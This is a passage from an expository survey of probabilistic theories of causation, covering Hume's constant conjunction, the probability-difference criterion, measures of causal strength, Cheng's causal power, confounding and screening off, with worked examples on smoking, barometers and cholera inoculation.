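Neither sufficiency nor necessity can exceed 1, so ΔP reaches 1 only when both do, which means C is both sufficient and necessary for E. ΔP is above zero whenever the two add up to more than 1. In the Australian figures, smoking has a sufficiency of 0.14 for lung cancer and a necessity of 0.99, which add up to 1.13, so ΔP is positive.

The word "necessity" is misleading for values below 1. A value of 0.99 means that 99 per cent of never-smokers avoid lung cancer, not that almost all lung cancer patients have smoked. Any cause of a rare disease scores highly on this measure. In Guangzhou, the necessity of smoking for lung cancer was 0.98, although more than half of the patients had never smoked.

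Hume's definition nearly entails the criterion. If E always follows C but sometimes fails to occur, and P(C) lies strictly between 0 and 1, then P(E|C) is 1 and P(E) is below 1, so P(E|C) > P(E). Every constant conjunction therefore has a positive probability difference, unless the effect always happens or the cause is always present. The reverse does not hold, as smoking illustrates. Under Hume's fourth rule, the same cause always produces the same effect, and the same effect comes only from the same cause. A cause that satisfies both parts of the rule has P(E|C) = 1 and P(E|not-C) = 0, so its ΔP is 1, the highest possible value.

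"Always" and "with probability 1" mean the same thing only when a probability is a proportion in a finite class. If it is the limit of a proportion in an infinite series, P(E|C) can be 1 even if E fails to follow C a thousand times. Hume also required a cause to precede its effect and be next to it. Suppes kept the first condition, but the inequality alone includes neither.

Comolatti and Hoel follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in taking Hume's "constant conjunction" to mean correlation, which they measure by P(C) × P(not-C) × ΔP. On this reading, Hume's theory and the probability-difference criterion always identify the same causes. But the reading leaves out the word "all" in Hume's definition. Smoking would count as constantly conjoined with lung cancer, even though most smokers never get it, and a conjunction without exceptions would have a value of zero if the effect would have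 happened anyway.

Spohn keeps closer to the traditional theory. He says that, given the circumstances, an event is impossible, necessary, or neither. A sufficient condition makes the effect necessary when it would not otherwise have been, and a necessary condition makes the effect possible when it would otherwise have been impossible. Either way, the cause moves the effect up a three-step scale from impossible to necessary. Replacing the three steps with probabilities from 0 to 1 gives the idea that a cause raises the probability of its effect. Spohn adds that it does so "under the obtaining circumstances", and he attributes the failures of Suppes's first definition to the lack of that phrase.

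P(E|not-C) describes what happened in other cases, where C was absent, while Hume's added clause, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed", is about what would have happened in a particular case if C had been absent. The probability can therefore be zero when the clause is false. Suppose that the London workers leave only when the Manchester hooters sound. Then P(E|not-C) is zero, but silencing the hooters today would not have kept anyone at work. The probability can also be above zero when the clause is true. One per cent of never-smokers get lung cancer, but Jill might still have avoided hers if she had never smoked.

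### Four test cases

The two accounts disagree about several standard examples. For the barometer, assume that a storm follows every fall in the mercury.

| Candidate cause and effect | Probability of effect with the cause | Probability without it | Constant conjunction | ΔP above zero | Is it a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, lung cancer by 80 | 0.14 | 0.01 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hexing salt, salt dissolving in water | 1 | 1 | Yes | No | No |
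| Falling barometer, storm | 1 | Below 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earth's gravity, dropped stone falling | 1 | Undefined | Yes | Undefined | Yes |

A follower of Hume can say that smoking is part of a fuller condition that is always followed by lung cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that nobody has observed such a condition. People believe that smoking causes lung cancer because smokers get it much more often than non-smokers, and the criterion refers directly to that evidence. This reply concerns how people know that smoking is a cause, so it does not rule out an unknown condition of the kind Hume's follower needs.

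Henry Kyburg described the hexed salt example in 1965. A sorcerer casts a spell on some salt, which then dissolves in water. All hexed salt does this, so the constant conjunction is perfect. But ordinary salt dissolves too, so ΔP is zero and hexing does not count as a cause. This is the clearest advantage of looking at cases without C, though a regularity theorist can get the same result from Mackie's requirement that no factor in a cluster be redundant, because salt and water are enough without the spell.

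The result also depends on the comparison. Let C be "being hexed salt", and let the population be every solid dropped into water, including sand and pebbles. Many of the other solids don't dissolve, so ΔP is now positive. To find out whether the *spell* matters, one must compare hexed salt with unhexed salt. The criterion does not specify which comparison to make.

Constant conjunction and the probability-difference criterion both wrongly count a falling barometer as a cause of storms, because a drop in air pressure lowers the mercury and also brings the storm. Requiring causes to precede their effects does not help, since the mercury falls before the storm arrives. For Suppes, the falling barometer is a prima facie cause but a spurious one.

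Gravity is a problem for the probability-difference criterion but not for constant conjunction. Every stone that people drop on Earth is subject to gravity, so there are no cases without it from which to calculate P(E|not-C), and ΔP has no value. Some mathematical methods define conditional probabilities even when the condition has probability zero, but on a frequency reading there are still no cases to count. The alternative form, P(E|C) > P(E), wrongly implies that gravity does not cause the stones to fall, because both probabilities are 1. If stones released in deep space were added to the population, gravity would raise the probability of falling, but only because the population had changed.

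### Measuring causal strength

The criterion uses only the sign of ΔP. It is natural to treat the size of ΔP as the strength of the cause, but there are other ways to combine the same two probabilities. Fitelson and Hitchcock (2011), in *Probabilistic Measures of Causal Strength*, survey the main proposals and try to characterize what each one measures. Three of them are

- the difference, P(E|C) − P(E|not-C), which Eells used;
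- the ratio, P(E|C) / P(E|not-C), which David Lewis used; and
- Good's measure, log [(1 − P(E|not-C)) / (1 − P(E|C))], which compares the probabilities that the effect does *not* happen.

These measures always agree on whether C raises the probability of E, but they can disagree about which of two causes is stronger. Three examples from earlier are enough to produce three different rankings (with natural logarithms):

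| Cause and effect | Probability with the cause | Probability without it | Difference | Ratio | Good's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, lung cancer by 80 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 14 | 0.14 |
| Inoculation, escaping cholera | 0.989 | 0.878 | 0.11 | 1.13 | 2.43 |
| Low vitamin A, lung cancer | 0.0053 | 0.0009 | 0.004 | 6.0 | 0.004 |

Smoking is the strongest cause as measured by the difference, followed by inoculation and then low vitamin A. Inoculation ranks last on the ratio but first on Good's measure. Causes of rare effects tend to score higher on the ratio, because a small increase can multiply a very low probability many times, while Good's measure is higher for causes that make an effect almost certain. Most people in Calcutta would have escaped cholera without inoculation, so it could not raise the probability of escaping by much, but it removed nine-tenths of the remaining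 risk.

The maximum values of these measures correspond to necessity, sufficiency or both. If E never happens without C, the ratio is infinite, even if C produces E only once in a thousand cases. Good's measure is infinite for any constant conjunction, where E always happens with C, provided that E sometimes fails to happen without C. The probability difference reaches its maximum only when C is both necessary and sufficient for E.

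The choice of measure can also matter for practical questions, such as where a vaccine worked best. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, reprints the counts from several of the cholera epidemics. On the tea estates of Cachar, the disease attacked 0.47 per cent of inoculated workers and 3.02 per cent of the others. In Singaradja, in the Dutch East Indies, the figures were 0.12 and 0.99 per cent. If the groups were comparable, inoculation prevented more cases per thousand people in Cachar, about 26 against 9, but it divided the risk by 8.1 in Singaradja and only by 6.5 in Cachar. The epidemic in Singaradja was so mild that even a perfect vaccine could have prevented only ten cases per thousand people.

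Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, argues that the difference is the right measure. One of his arguments concerns effects made up of several alternatives. Suppose that setting more homework raises the proportion of students who pass with honours from 10 to 20 per cent and the proportion who get an ordinary pass from 50 to 60 per cent, so that the overall pass rate rises from 60 to 80 per cent. Sprenger holds that homework must then be a stronger cause of passing in general than of passing with honours, because it promotes both kinds of pass. The difference agrees, since it is 0.20 for passing in general and 0.10 for passing with honours, but the ratio is lower for passing in general (1.33) than for passing with honours (2). Sprenger proves that only difference measures always meet this requirement, assuming that strength depends on how probable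 the effect is with the cause and with some alternative to it.

One can accept the theorem and still reject the requirement. A defender of the ratio can say that homework doubles the rate of honours but raises the pass rate by a much smaller factor, so its effect on honours is stronger. Sprenger's probabilities describe what happens when someone sets C from outside, so his measure assigns the barometer no influence over storms. Observed frequencies may give a different number.

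Comolatti and Hoel see less need to choose a single measure. They examined a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields, and found that all of them are based on sufficiency and necessity or on generalisations of them. This explains why the measures often behave alike, but not which one to use when their rankings differ, as they do for smoking and inoculation.

Some philosophers question whether a theory of causation should be about raising probabilities. Weinberger (2025), in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, notes that newer theories represent causes with graphs, in which an arrow from C to E does not specify whether C makes E more or less likely. Working out the direction and size of the effect requires the probabilities and further causal assumptions. On this approach, inoculation is causally relevant to both catching cholera and escaping it. The probability-difference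 criterion counts inoculation only as a cause of escaping cholera, and many defenders of the criterion would say that inoculation prevents the disease.

Psychologists use ΔP to model how people judge causes. On this model, a gardener who has given fertiliser to some plants and not to others judges its effect by comparing the proportion that flower in each group. In Patricia Cheng's rival model, people use this difference to estimate the cause's power to produce its effect. Either model could be right about how people judge causes even if the criterion is wrong about causation. For example, someone who knew only that storms follow falls in the barometer might well conclude, as ΔP predicts, that the barometer causes the storms, and would be mistaken.

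## How strict regularities produce probability differences

Hume's definition requires that a cause always be followed by its effect, so one that sometimes fails to produce it looks like a counterexample. Hume knew of many such causes and thought they only seemed irregular. In Section VI of the *Enquiry*, which *Hume's Enquiry and Associated Texts* reprints, he contrasts fire, which has always burned people, with rhubarb, which does not purge everyone who takes it, and opium, which does not put everyone to sleep. He says philosophers suppose that something hidden in the patient's body prevented the effect, rather than attributing the failure to any irregularity in nature.

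Hume compares two explanations of a stopped clock in *Of the probability of causes*, a section of the *Treatise*. A peasant can say only that the clock often goes wrong. A clockmaker knows that the spring always acts on the wheels in the same way, and finds a grain of dust that has jammed them. Philosophers conclude from many such cases that the connection between cause and effect is always equally necessary, and that apparent exceptions come from hidden opposing causes. What ordinary people call chance is "nothing but a secret and conceal'd cause". Hume repeats the clock example in *Of Liberty and Necessity* and extends it to medicine and conduct. A physician whose remedy fails still believes that the body follows regular laws, because it is "a mighty complicated machine". Similarly, a usually obliging man may give a peevish answer because he has toothache.

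Hume's argument for hidden causes rests on experience, but he overstates what experience supports. He says that hidden causes at first seem only possible, and that closer inspection makes them certain. Clockmakers often find the dust that stopped a clock. But when a medicine works for one patient and not another, nobody has found the relevant difference in every such case, and someone who attributes each unexplained failure to an undiscovered cause has stopped counting failures as evidence.

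Hume adds that people would form the same expectations if they did not believe in hidden causes. If nineteen ships in twenty have returned before, someone watching twenty ships leave port expects nineteen to return. Every past voyage has the same weight, and the proportion that returned determines how strongly one expects any single ship to return. So Hume has an account of irregular causes, but its probabilities measure strength of belief, and his definition of a cause stays strict. The dissertation *Probability and Causality* judges this account inadequate but treats it as the basis of later discussions.

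### From a strict regularity to ΔP

Hume does not explain why a cause with hidden partners should make its effect more probable. If the cause is one of Mackie's INUS conditions, one can prove that it does, given an assumption about independence. Suppose that

E ↔ (C & A) or D.

If C is smoking and E is lung cancer, A stands for everything else that smoking needs to produce the disease, and D stands for all the other sufficient clusters combined. Every case of E has a sufficient condition, so nothing here happens by chance, but an investigator sees only C and E.

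Let P(A) = a and P(D) = d, and assume that C, A and D are independent, so that knowing about any of them, or any combination, gives no information about the rest. When C is present, E occurs if A or D does. Adding a and d counts the cases with both A and D twice, so one must subtract them once:

P(E|C) = a + d − ad.

When C is absent, only D can bring about E:

P(E|not-C) = d.

Subtracting the second probability from the first gives

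ΔP = a − ad = a(1 − d).

If a = 0.3 and d = 0.1, then among 1,000 people with C, 300 also have A and get E. Of the other 700, 70 have D and also get E, for a total of 370. Among 1,000 people without C, only the 100 with D get E. ΔP is therefore 0.37 − 0.10 = 0.27.

ΔP is positive whenever A sometimes occurs and D sometimes doesn't. A regularity with no exceptions can thus produce the kind of evidence that seemed to count against Hume. C raises the probability of E even though 63 per cent of the people with C never get E. David Papineau has built a theory of causation on regularities with independent parts like these.

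ΔP equals a(1 − d), the proportion of people who have A but not D. These people get E if and only if C is present, while C makes no difference to anyone else. A ΔP of 0.27 is therefore an average over the 27 per cent of people for whom C determines whether they get E and the 73 per cent on whom it has no effect.

### Causal power

Since P(E|not-C) equals d, dividing ΔP by 1 − P(E|not-C) recovers a:

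a = ΔP / (1 − P(E|not-C)).

In the example this is 0.27/0.9, or 0.3. The investigator can therefore work out how common A is without knowing what A is. The Australian figures for smoking and lung cancer give 0.13/0.99, or about 0.13. If the assumptions hold, about 13 per cent of smokers have whatever other factors combine with smoking to cause the disease.

*From Covariation to Causation* (Cheng, 1997) derives the same formula without a hidden factor A. Cheng assumes that C, when present, produces E with a certain probability, called its causal power, and that other causes produce E independently of C. Causal power replaces a, and the algebra is the same. *Assessing Interactive Causal Influence* (Novick and Cheng, 2004) extends the theory to causes that act only in combination, as C and A do here.

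A sufficient cause has a power of 1, however often the effect occurs without it, unless the effect always occurs. Power therefore measures how close a cause comes to constant conjunction. If C has power a, Good's measure of causal strength equals −log(1 − a), so it ranks causes in the same order as power does. This explains the odd rankings that Good's measure produced. Inoculation against cholera came first because its power to make people escape the disease was about 0.91.

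When the effect always happens even without the candidate cause, the formula divides zero by zero and power has no value. Cheng illustrates this with an allergy test. A doctor scratched a grid on Cheng's back and put a different food on each scratch, and hives appeared at every spot. But Cheng was also allergic to scratching, so ΔP was zero for every food and the test gave no information about any of them. In the algebra, d = 1 makes ΔP zero whatever the value of a. The hexed salt from the last section has the same problem, because ΔP would be zero even if the spell could dissolve salt by itself. Any reason to think the spell does nothing has to come from elsewhere, such as hexing something that does not normally dissolve.

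### Do people judge by ΔP or by power?

Buehner, Cheng and Clifford (2003), in *From Covariation to Causation*, tested which of the two quantities people use. In their clearest experiment, 51 students in Los Angeles imagined working for a distributor of allergy medicines and judged whether each of ten medicines caused headaches, prevented them or did neither. For each medicine, a screen showed the faces of 36 patients who had taken it and 36 who had not, with a frown for a headache and a smile for none. The experimenters told the students that patients had been assigned to the two groups at random. Students who thought a medicine caused headaches then estimated how many out of 100 people *without* headaches would have one if they took it.

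Four of the medicines bring out the difference between ΔP and power:

| Medicine | Headaches with it | Headaches without it | ΔP | Power | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 3 | 18 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 4 | 27 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75 |

The first three medicines have the same ΔP, but the students' median estimates followed power exactly. Medicine 4 has a higher ΔP than medicine 1 but a lower power. Thirty-nine students gave the higher estimate to medicine 1, and eleven gave it to medicine 4. Across all ten medicines, 80 per cent of the students matched power more often than any other rule, while 6 per cent matched ΔP most often.

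The wording of the question helped, because it asked how many headache-free people would get a headache, which is close to a definition of power. In an earlier experiment, Buehner and colleagues had asked students to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly something caused or prevented an effect, and 56 of the 109 students answered mainly by power and 53 mainly by ΔP. They think this question was ambiguous, because it could mean "How much difference does the cause make among these cases, some of which would have had the effect anyway?", to which ΔP is the right answer. They also argue that if people simply worked out ΔP, a clearer question would not have changed their answers. Together, the two experiments suggest that people can estimate either quantity and that the question affects which one they give. This is a weaker conclusion than that people mean power when they talk about the strength of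 a cause.

### When the other causes are not independent

The derivation fails if D is correlated with C. D then has one probability among people with C and another among people without it, and ΔP becomes

ΔP = a × [1 − P(D|C)] + [P(D|C) − P(D|not-C)].

The first term is due to C and the second only to the uneven spread of the other causes. The second term can be large enough to create a probability difference or to hide one:

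| | a | P(D given C) | P(D given not-C) | P(E given C) | P(E given not-C) | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D independent of C | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| C idle, D commoner with C | 0 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| D rarer with C | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |

Someone who observes only C and E cannot distinguish the first two rows, although C has no effect in the second. The formula for power gives 0.3 for both. In the third row, C completes a sufficient condition for three people in ten, but its ΔP is zero.

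In Cheng's example, a person notices that mothers who breast-feed are more absent-minded than mothers who don't. Breast-feeding mothers may also be the ones who get up at night, and lack of sleep makes people absent-minded, so the difference could arise even if breast-feeding doesn't cause absent-mindedness. The next section covers hidden factors like this.

A correlation between C and A is less of a problem. A has no effect without C, so P(E|not-C) does not depend on A. If A and D remain independent among people with C, the calculation works as before, except that a is now the proportion of those people who have A, rather than the proportion of the whole population.

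### Does statistical reasoning presuppose determinism?

A follower of Hume can therefore explain a probability difference by a hidden factor, but someone who believes in chance can explain it without one. Perhaps three in ten people with C also have the hidden factor A. Or perhaps there is no A, and C gives each person a 30 per cent chance of E, with nothing else determining whether E occurs. Both explanations predict the same frequencies, so we cannot tell from a table of counts which is correct.

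Hesslow (1981), in *Causality and Determinism*, argues that scientists use the concept of causation in a way that presupposes determinism. The version of determinism at issue comes from Anscombe, who stated it in order to question it. It holds that if an effect follows in one case but not in another that seems similar, there must be some further relevant difference between them. Hume's sixth rule is much the same.

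One of Hesslow's arguments concerns reasoning by elimination. Suppes recounts the example of Jones, who recovers from a disease that had always been fatal after taking a newly discovered medicine. Doctors conclude that the medicine cured Jones, because no other likely cause was present. In the notation above, E occurred and D did not, so C and A must have occurred. If people could recover for no reason, ruling out the other causes would not prove that the medicine was responsible.

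Suppes replies that doctors hardly ever meet such a case, since some untreated patients recover from almost every disease. He also thinks that a weaker premise, that *most* recoveries have an identifiable cause, would support the same conclusion. An invented example makes this plausible. Suppose that the medicine cures 30 per cent of patients and that 1 per cent of the rest recover for no reason. Of 1,000 treated patients, 300 recover because of the medicine and 7 without any cause. If a treated patient recovers, doctors cannot be certain that the medicine was the cause, but the probability is about 98 per cent.

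Another gap in the argument is that elimination requires every recovery to have some cause, but doesn't require the medicine always to work. One can consistently hold that nobody recovers without a cause and that the medicine cures one patient but fails to cure another who is exactly like the first. Only the second claim conflicts with determinism in Anscombe's sense, and reasoning by elimination doesn't rule it out.

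Hesslow's other argument is harder to answer. If all general causal relations are statistical, he writes, we must either "accept invalid inferences" or stop talking about individual causation. Suppes agrees that the inference is not logically valid but denies that it needs to be. Someone who knows the average life expectancy of a 45-year-old American man can use it to estimate how long a particular man will live, then revise the estimate after learning about his health and ancestry. Rosen had already defended Suppes against two earlier objections by Hesslow in *In Defense of a Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1978), and argued that some of the wider issues Hesslow had raised favour a probabilistic view.

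Suppes's example is about predicting an event, though, while Hesslow asks what caused an event that has already happened. Of the 370 people in the earlier example who have C and get E, 300 have A and 70 have only D. The probability that C contributed to a given person's E is therefore 300/370, or 81 per cent. For Hesslow, this probability reflects ordinary ignorance about whether the person had A. If no factor like A exists, it is much less clear what the 81 per cent is a probability of. Someone who believes in chance needs a further account of what it is for C to produce E on one occasion and not on another. But determinism does not make the inference valid either, since a doctor who knows the general regularity cannot infer from it which patients have A.

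### Chance in physics

The best case for events without sufficient conditions comes from quantum mechanics. On the usual understanding of the theory, two atoms of a radioactive element can be alike in every respect, yet one decays today and the other lasts for a century.

Suppes grants that a determinist can always invent a hidden factor to account for ordinary data. He and Mario Zanotti proved that if correlated events have a joint probability distribution (a consistent assignment of probabilities to every combination of them), one can construct a common cause that determines exactly which of the events occur. The construction is purely mathematical, so it is not evidence that such a cause exists. But the results of some quantum measurements have no joint distribution, and Suppes says that no common cause of these results is consistent with quantum mechanics.

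Quantum mechanics does not quite refute determinism. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a deterministic version of the theory that makes the same predictions as the usual one. In Bohm's version, however, what happens in one place can depend instantly on what happens far away. A follower of Hume who adopts it keeps constant conjunction but has to give up the rule that causes are next to their effects.

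Alternatively, the regularity theorist can accept that some events have no cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hume's theory requires every *effect*, not every event, to have a sufficient cause. This position runs into trouble when chance events have large consequences. Suppose someone puts a radioactive source beside a detector wired to a bell, and the bell rings within a minute. Most people would say that putting the source there caused the ringing. But if nothing settled in advance whether an atom would decay in that minute, no set of earlier conditions that includes placing the source is always followed by ringing, so the regularity theorist must deny that placing it was a cause. The regularity theorist would also have to deny that radiation causes leukaemia if the damage depends on chance at the level of atoms.

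Defenders of probabilistic causation can count the source as a cause because it makes the bell more likely to ring. But they must also accept that two cases can be exactly alike and end differently, with no explanation of the difference. They also need probabilities that are more than the proportion of people with a hidden factor. Propensities are the obvious candidate, but they are hard to distinguish from the powers Hume questioned.

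Believing in chance does not settle when to stop looking for causes. Suppes says it is difficult to determine when there are no further causes to identify, and that finding one cause need not end an investigation. If a medicine fails in some patients, their doctor therefore has as much reason as Hume's clockmaker to look for a difference between those patients and the others, though there may not be one.

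## Confounding: when a common cause raises the probability

A factor that has no influence on an effect can still have a positive ΔP if the effect's real causes tend to accompany it. For example, low air pressure causes both a falling barometer reading and storms (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this example from a 1969 paper by Richard Jeffrey). Low pressure is a confounder, meaning a factor that influences both the candidate cause and the effect and so distorts ΔP.

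### The barometer in numbers

Suppose that the pressure is low on 20 per cent of days. The barometer, which is not a very good one, falls on 95 per cent of those days and on 5 per cent of the others. Storms follow on 70 per cent of the low-pressure days and on 10 per cent of the others, and on days with the same pressure they are equally common whether or not the barometer falls. Over 1,000 days, this gives:

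| | Days | Storms | Share with a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, barometer falls | 190 | 133 | 0.70 |
| Low pressure, barometer does not fall | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Other days, barometer falls | 40 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Other days, barometer does not fall | 760 | 76 | 0.10 |

Let C be a fall in the barometer, E a storm and B low pressure. In 1,000 days, the barometer falls on 230, and 137 of those have storms, so P(E|C) is 0.596. Of the 770 days without a fall, 83 have storms, so P(E|not-C) is 0.108. ΔP is therefore about 0.49, nearly four times the figure for smoking and lung cancer in the Australian data. But once the days are divided by pressure, a storm is equally likely with or without a fall. Its probability is 0.70 on low-pressure days and 0.10 on other days, so ΔP is 0 in both groups. The overall difference arises because 190 of the 230 days with a fall have low pressure, compared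 with 10 of the 770 days without one.

A general formula gives the size of the effect. Write b for P(B), c₁ and c₀ for the probabilities of C with and without B, and e₁ and e₀ for the probabilities of E with and without B. If C and E are independent once B is fixed, then

P(C & E) = bc₁e₁ + (1 − b)c₀e₀.

The product P(C) × P(E) is [bc₁ + (1 − b)c₀] × [be₁ + (1 − b)e₀]. Multiplying this out and subtracting it from P(C & E) leaves b(1 − b)(c₁e₁ − c₁e₀ − c₀e₁ + c₀e₀), which factorises:

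P(C & E) − P(C) × P(E) = P(B) × P(not-B) × (c₁ − c₀) × (e₁ − e₀).

The left-hand side is the probability that both events occur, minus what that probability would be if they were independent. For the barometer, it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.0864. If falls and storms were independent, we would expect both on about 51 days in 1,000, but both occur on 137. Dividing 0.0864 by P(C) × P(not-C) gives the ΔP of 0.49.

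The excess is zero unless both brackets differ from zero, so a factor that influences only the barometer or only the weather does not confound the comparison. If B raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other, the spurious difference is negative, so a confounder can also hide a real effect or reverse its sign.

Constant conjunction can also make the barometer's fall look like a cause of the storm. Suppose that the barometer falls only on low-pressure days and that a storm follows every low-pressure day. Then a storm follows every fall, even if the barometer misses half the low-pressure days. The Manchester hooters have the same structure, with five o'clock as the common cause. Replacing constant conjunction with probabilities makes such mistakes more frequent, because an imperfect correlation is then enough to mislead. But it also suggests a way to detect them, by checking whether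 a fall still raises the probability of a storm when the pressure is held fixed.

### Conjunctive forks and screening off

Reichenbach built this check into his theory through the idea of screening off. In symbols, B screens off C from E when

P(E|B & C) = P(E|B).

Low pressure screens off the barometer from the storm, since both sides equal 0.70. So does its absence, with 0.10 on both sides. Reichenbach described the whole pattern as a conjunctive fork, which Salmon restates as four conditions. In the present notation they are

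1. P(C & E|B) = P(C|B) × P(E|B);
2. P(C & E|not-B) = P(C|not-B) × P(E|not-B);
3. P(C|B) > P(C|not-B); and
4. P(E|B) > P(E|not-B).

The first two conditions restate screening off. By the definition of conditional probability, P(C & E|B) always equals P(C|B) × P(E|B & C). Setting this equal to the right-hand side of the first condition and dividing by P(C|B) gives P(E|B & C) = P(E|B). The last two conditions make both brackets in the formula for the excess positive, so C and E are positively correlated for any four probabilities that fit the pattern.

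Reichenbach wanted to use forks to explain coincidences. If many people in a dormitory fall ill on the same night, spoiled food at dinner explains it. The spoiled food makes each person's illness more probable, and once we know about the food, one person's illness is no further evidence about another's. Reichenbach then proposed that every correlation has some causal explanation, which is a much stronger claim than that forks explain some correlations.

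Suppes used screening off to sort prima facie causes into spurious and genuine ones. A partition is a set of alternatives of which exactly one must occur, such as "low pressure" and "not low pressure". A prima facie cause C of E is spurious, and so not genuine, if there is a partition B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ of events earlier than C such that, for every alternative,

P(E|C & Bᵢ) = P(E|Bᵢ).

Suppes had also offered a looser definition in 1970, on which a single earlier event could be enough to make a cause spurious. Spohn objects that almost any cause would then be spurious because of something that could have happened but did not. For example, if a very rare mutation made lung cancer certain, smoking would make no difference among its carriers, and on the looser definition this alone could make smoking a spurious cause for everyone else. Spohn would instead require that the earlier event actually occurred.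 The definition with a partition avoids the problem differently, because smoking would still make a difference among people without the mutation.

The result also depends on how finely the partition divides the cases. Suppose that on 100 of the 200 low-pressure days the pressure is very low, the barometer always falls and storms follow 90 per cent of the time. On the other 100 the pressure is only fairly low, the barometer falls 90 per cent of the time and half the days have storms. Over all 200 days, the barometer still falls 95 per cent of the time and storms still follow 70 per cent of the time. Storms now follow 135 of the 190 falls but only 5 of the 10 days without a fall, giving a ΔP of 0.21. Someone who recorded only "low" and "not low" would conclude that the barometer had some influence over the weather. With separate categories for very low and fairly low pressure, the difference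 disappears again.

### Why the screening event must come first

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reichenbach recognised that an intermediate cause, like a confounder, typically screens off one event from another. For example, unprotected sex causes AIDS only by causing HIV infection. Among people who already have the virus, those who caught it through sex are no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it another way, so infection screens off unprotected sex from AIDS.

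In Spohn's example, a central bank raises its interest rate, the amount of money in circulation falls, and then inflation falls. Given the amount of money, the bank's decision may make no further difference to inflation, but it still influenced inflation through the money supply.

If later events could make a cause spurious, every cause that works entirely through intermediate steps would be spurious. For example, if smoking causes cancer only by damaging lung cells, it would be a spurious cause. Reichenbach and Suppes therefore consider only screening events that come before the candidate cause (Reichenbach also allows simultaneous ones). When a later event screens off C, Suppes calls C an indirect cause. The equation for screening off is the same whether B is a common cause or an intermediate one, so only the timing of B distinguishes them.

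### The early bus

The fork does not reliably identify which event is the common cause. Salmon reports an example by Ellis Crasnow in which a man called Brown usually takes the 8.30 bus, reaches his office at about nine, makes himself coffee and reads the newspaper. On some mornings he takes the 7.30 bus instead, and on exactly those mornings his secretary has coffee ready when he arrives and somebody is there to meet him.

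The coffee and the visitor are correlated, and Brown's early bus plausibly satisfies all four of Reichenbach's conditions. Both are more probable when Brown takes the early bus, and once we know which bus he took, learning about the coffee doesn't change the probability of the visitor. But their common cause is an appointment that the secretary made by telephone the day before, and the bus ride causes neither of them.

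Brown takes the early bus if and only if there is such an appointment. Any probability conditional on the bus equals the same probability conditional on the appointment, so no requirement on these probabilities can distinguish the two. Salmon points out that similar examples are easy to construct. If the head of the dormitory realises that the food was bad and sends for a stomach pump before anyone falls ill, the call for the pump can form a fork with the illnesses.

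Suppes's test does better with the bus. The early bus is a prima facie cause of the coffee, but the appointment comes before it and screens it off, so the test correctly counts the bus as spurious. The test goes wrong when an earlier event perfectly predicts a real cause. Suppose the secretary writes each early appointment in a diary, writes nothing there otherwise, and makes early coffee because of what she reads in it. The telephone call comes before the diary entry, and given the call, the entry does not change the probability of coffee. The test therefore counts the entry as spurious too, even though it is a cause of the coffee.

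As it stands, Suppes's definition implies that a deterministic world, such as Hume believed in, has no genuine causes. In such a world, the possible states just before C can be divided into those that lead to E and those that do not. E is certain given a state of the first kind and impossible given a state of the second, and adding information about C changes neither probability. This partition therefore screens off C from E, which makes C spurious under the definition even when it obviously brings about E.

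### Artificial events

Nobody investigating lung cancer would use a partition of all possible states of the world, but one can contrive a similar partition for ordinary data. Suppes concedes that after the data are collected, it is easy to define events that make any prima facie cause spurious, as long as the probabilities are neither zero nor one.

The Guangzhou study, which had 719 lung cancer patients, illustrates how. Let B be "born at one of the exact moments when these patients were born". If nobody else in the study was born at those moments, everyone in B gets lung cancer, whether or not they smoke, and nobody outside B does. B therefore screens off smoking perfectly. People are born before they start smoking, so B also meets the condition on timing, and smoking counts as a spurious cause of lung cancer.

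Suppes replies that scientists do not take such a concept seriously until they have tested it on new data. A list of birth times from Guangzhou, for example, would be useless for predicting who falls ill in Oslo. He also proposes changing the definition so that a cause is genuine only relative to a given set of concepts for describing possible causes. A doctor's concepts include age, diet and exposure to asbestos, but not membership of the list. This restriction also excludes complete states of the world.

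On the second reply, the falling barometer is a genuine cause of storms relative to a set of concepts that includes barometers and storms but not air pressure. We could avoid this result by requiring the set to contain all the common causes, but the definition would then no longer be reductive. A defender could instead distinguish natural from unnatural properties, as Lewis did for laws. This would admit "low pressure" and exclude "born at one of these 719 moments". It would not rule out the diary case, because a telephone call is as ordinary an event as a diary entry.

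Without any restriction, the test is open-ended. One screening partition is enough to show that a cause is spurious, but failing to find one does not show that it is genuine, because the confounder may be unmeasured. Spohn adds that taking one earlier event into account may make C look spurious, and taking a second into account may make it look like a cause again. Logically, the process is certain to end only when the analysis includes everything that actually happened before C. Suppes thinks that in practice there is "no end to the analysis of data". Randomised trials offer another approach, but researchers cannot randomly assign people to smoke for forty years.

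### Fisher's gene

In the 1950s, R. A. Fisher argued that an unmeasured common cause might explain the correlation between smoking and lung cancer. In a 1957 letter to the *British Medical Journal*, he proposed two alternatives to the view that smoking causes the disease. The early stages of cancer might make people want to smoke, or a person's genotype, the set of genes they inherit, might cause both smoking and cancer.

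The second suggestion implies that genes influence smoking, and Fisher (1958), in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, offered evidence from male twins in Germany. Smoking habits differed distinctly in 12 of 51 pairs of identical twins (24 per cent), compared with 16 of 31 pairs of fraternal twins (just over half), who are no more alike genetically than other brothers. A writer in the *New Scientist* replied that identical twins might simply copy each other. Fisher (1958), in *Cancer and Smoking*, answered with figures for 53 more identical pairs, mostly girls, 27 of which had been separated at birth or shortly afterwards. Four of the separated pairs had unlike habits, compared with five of the 26 pairs who grew up together, so imitation could hardly explain why the separated twins were so alike.

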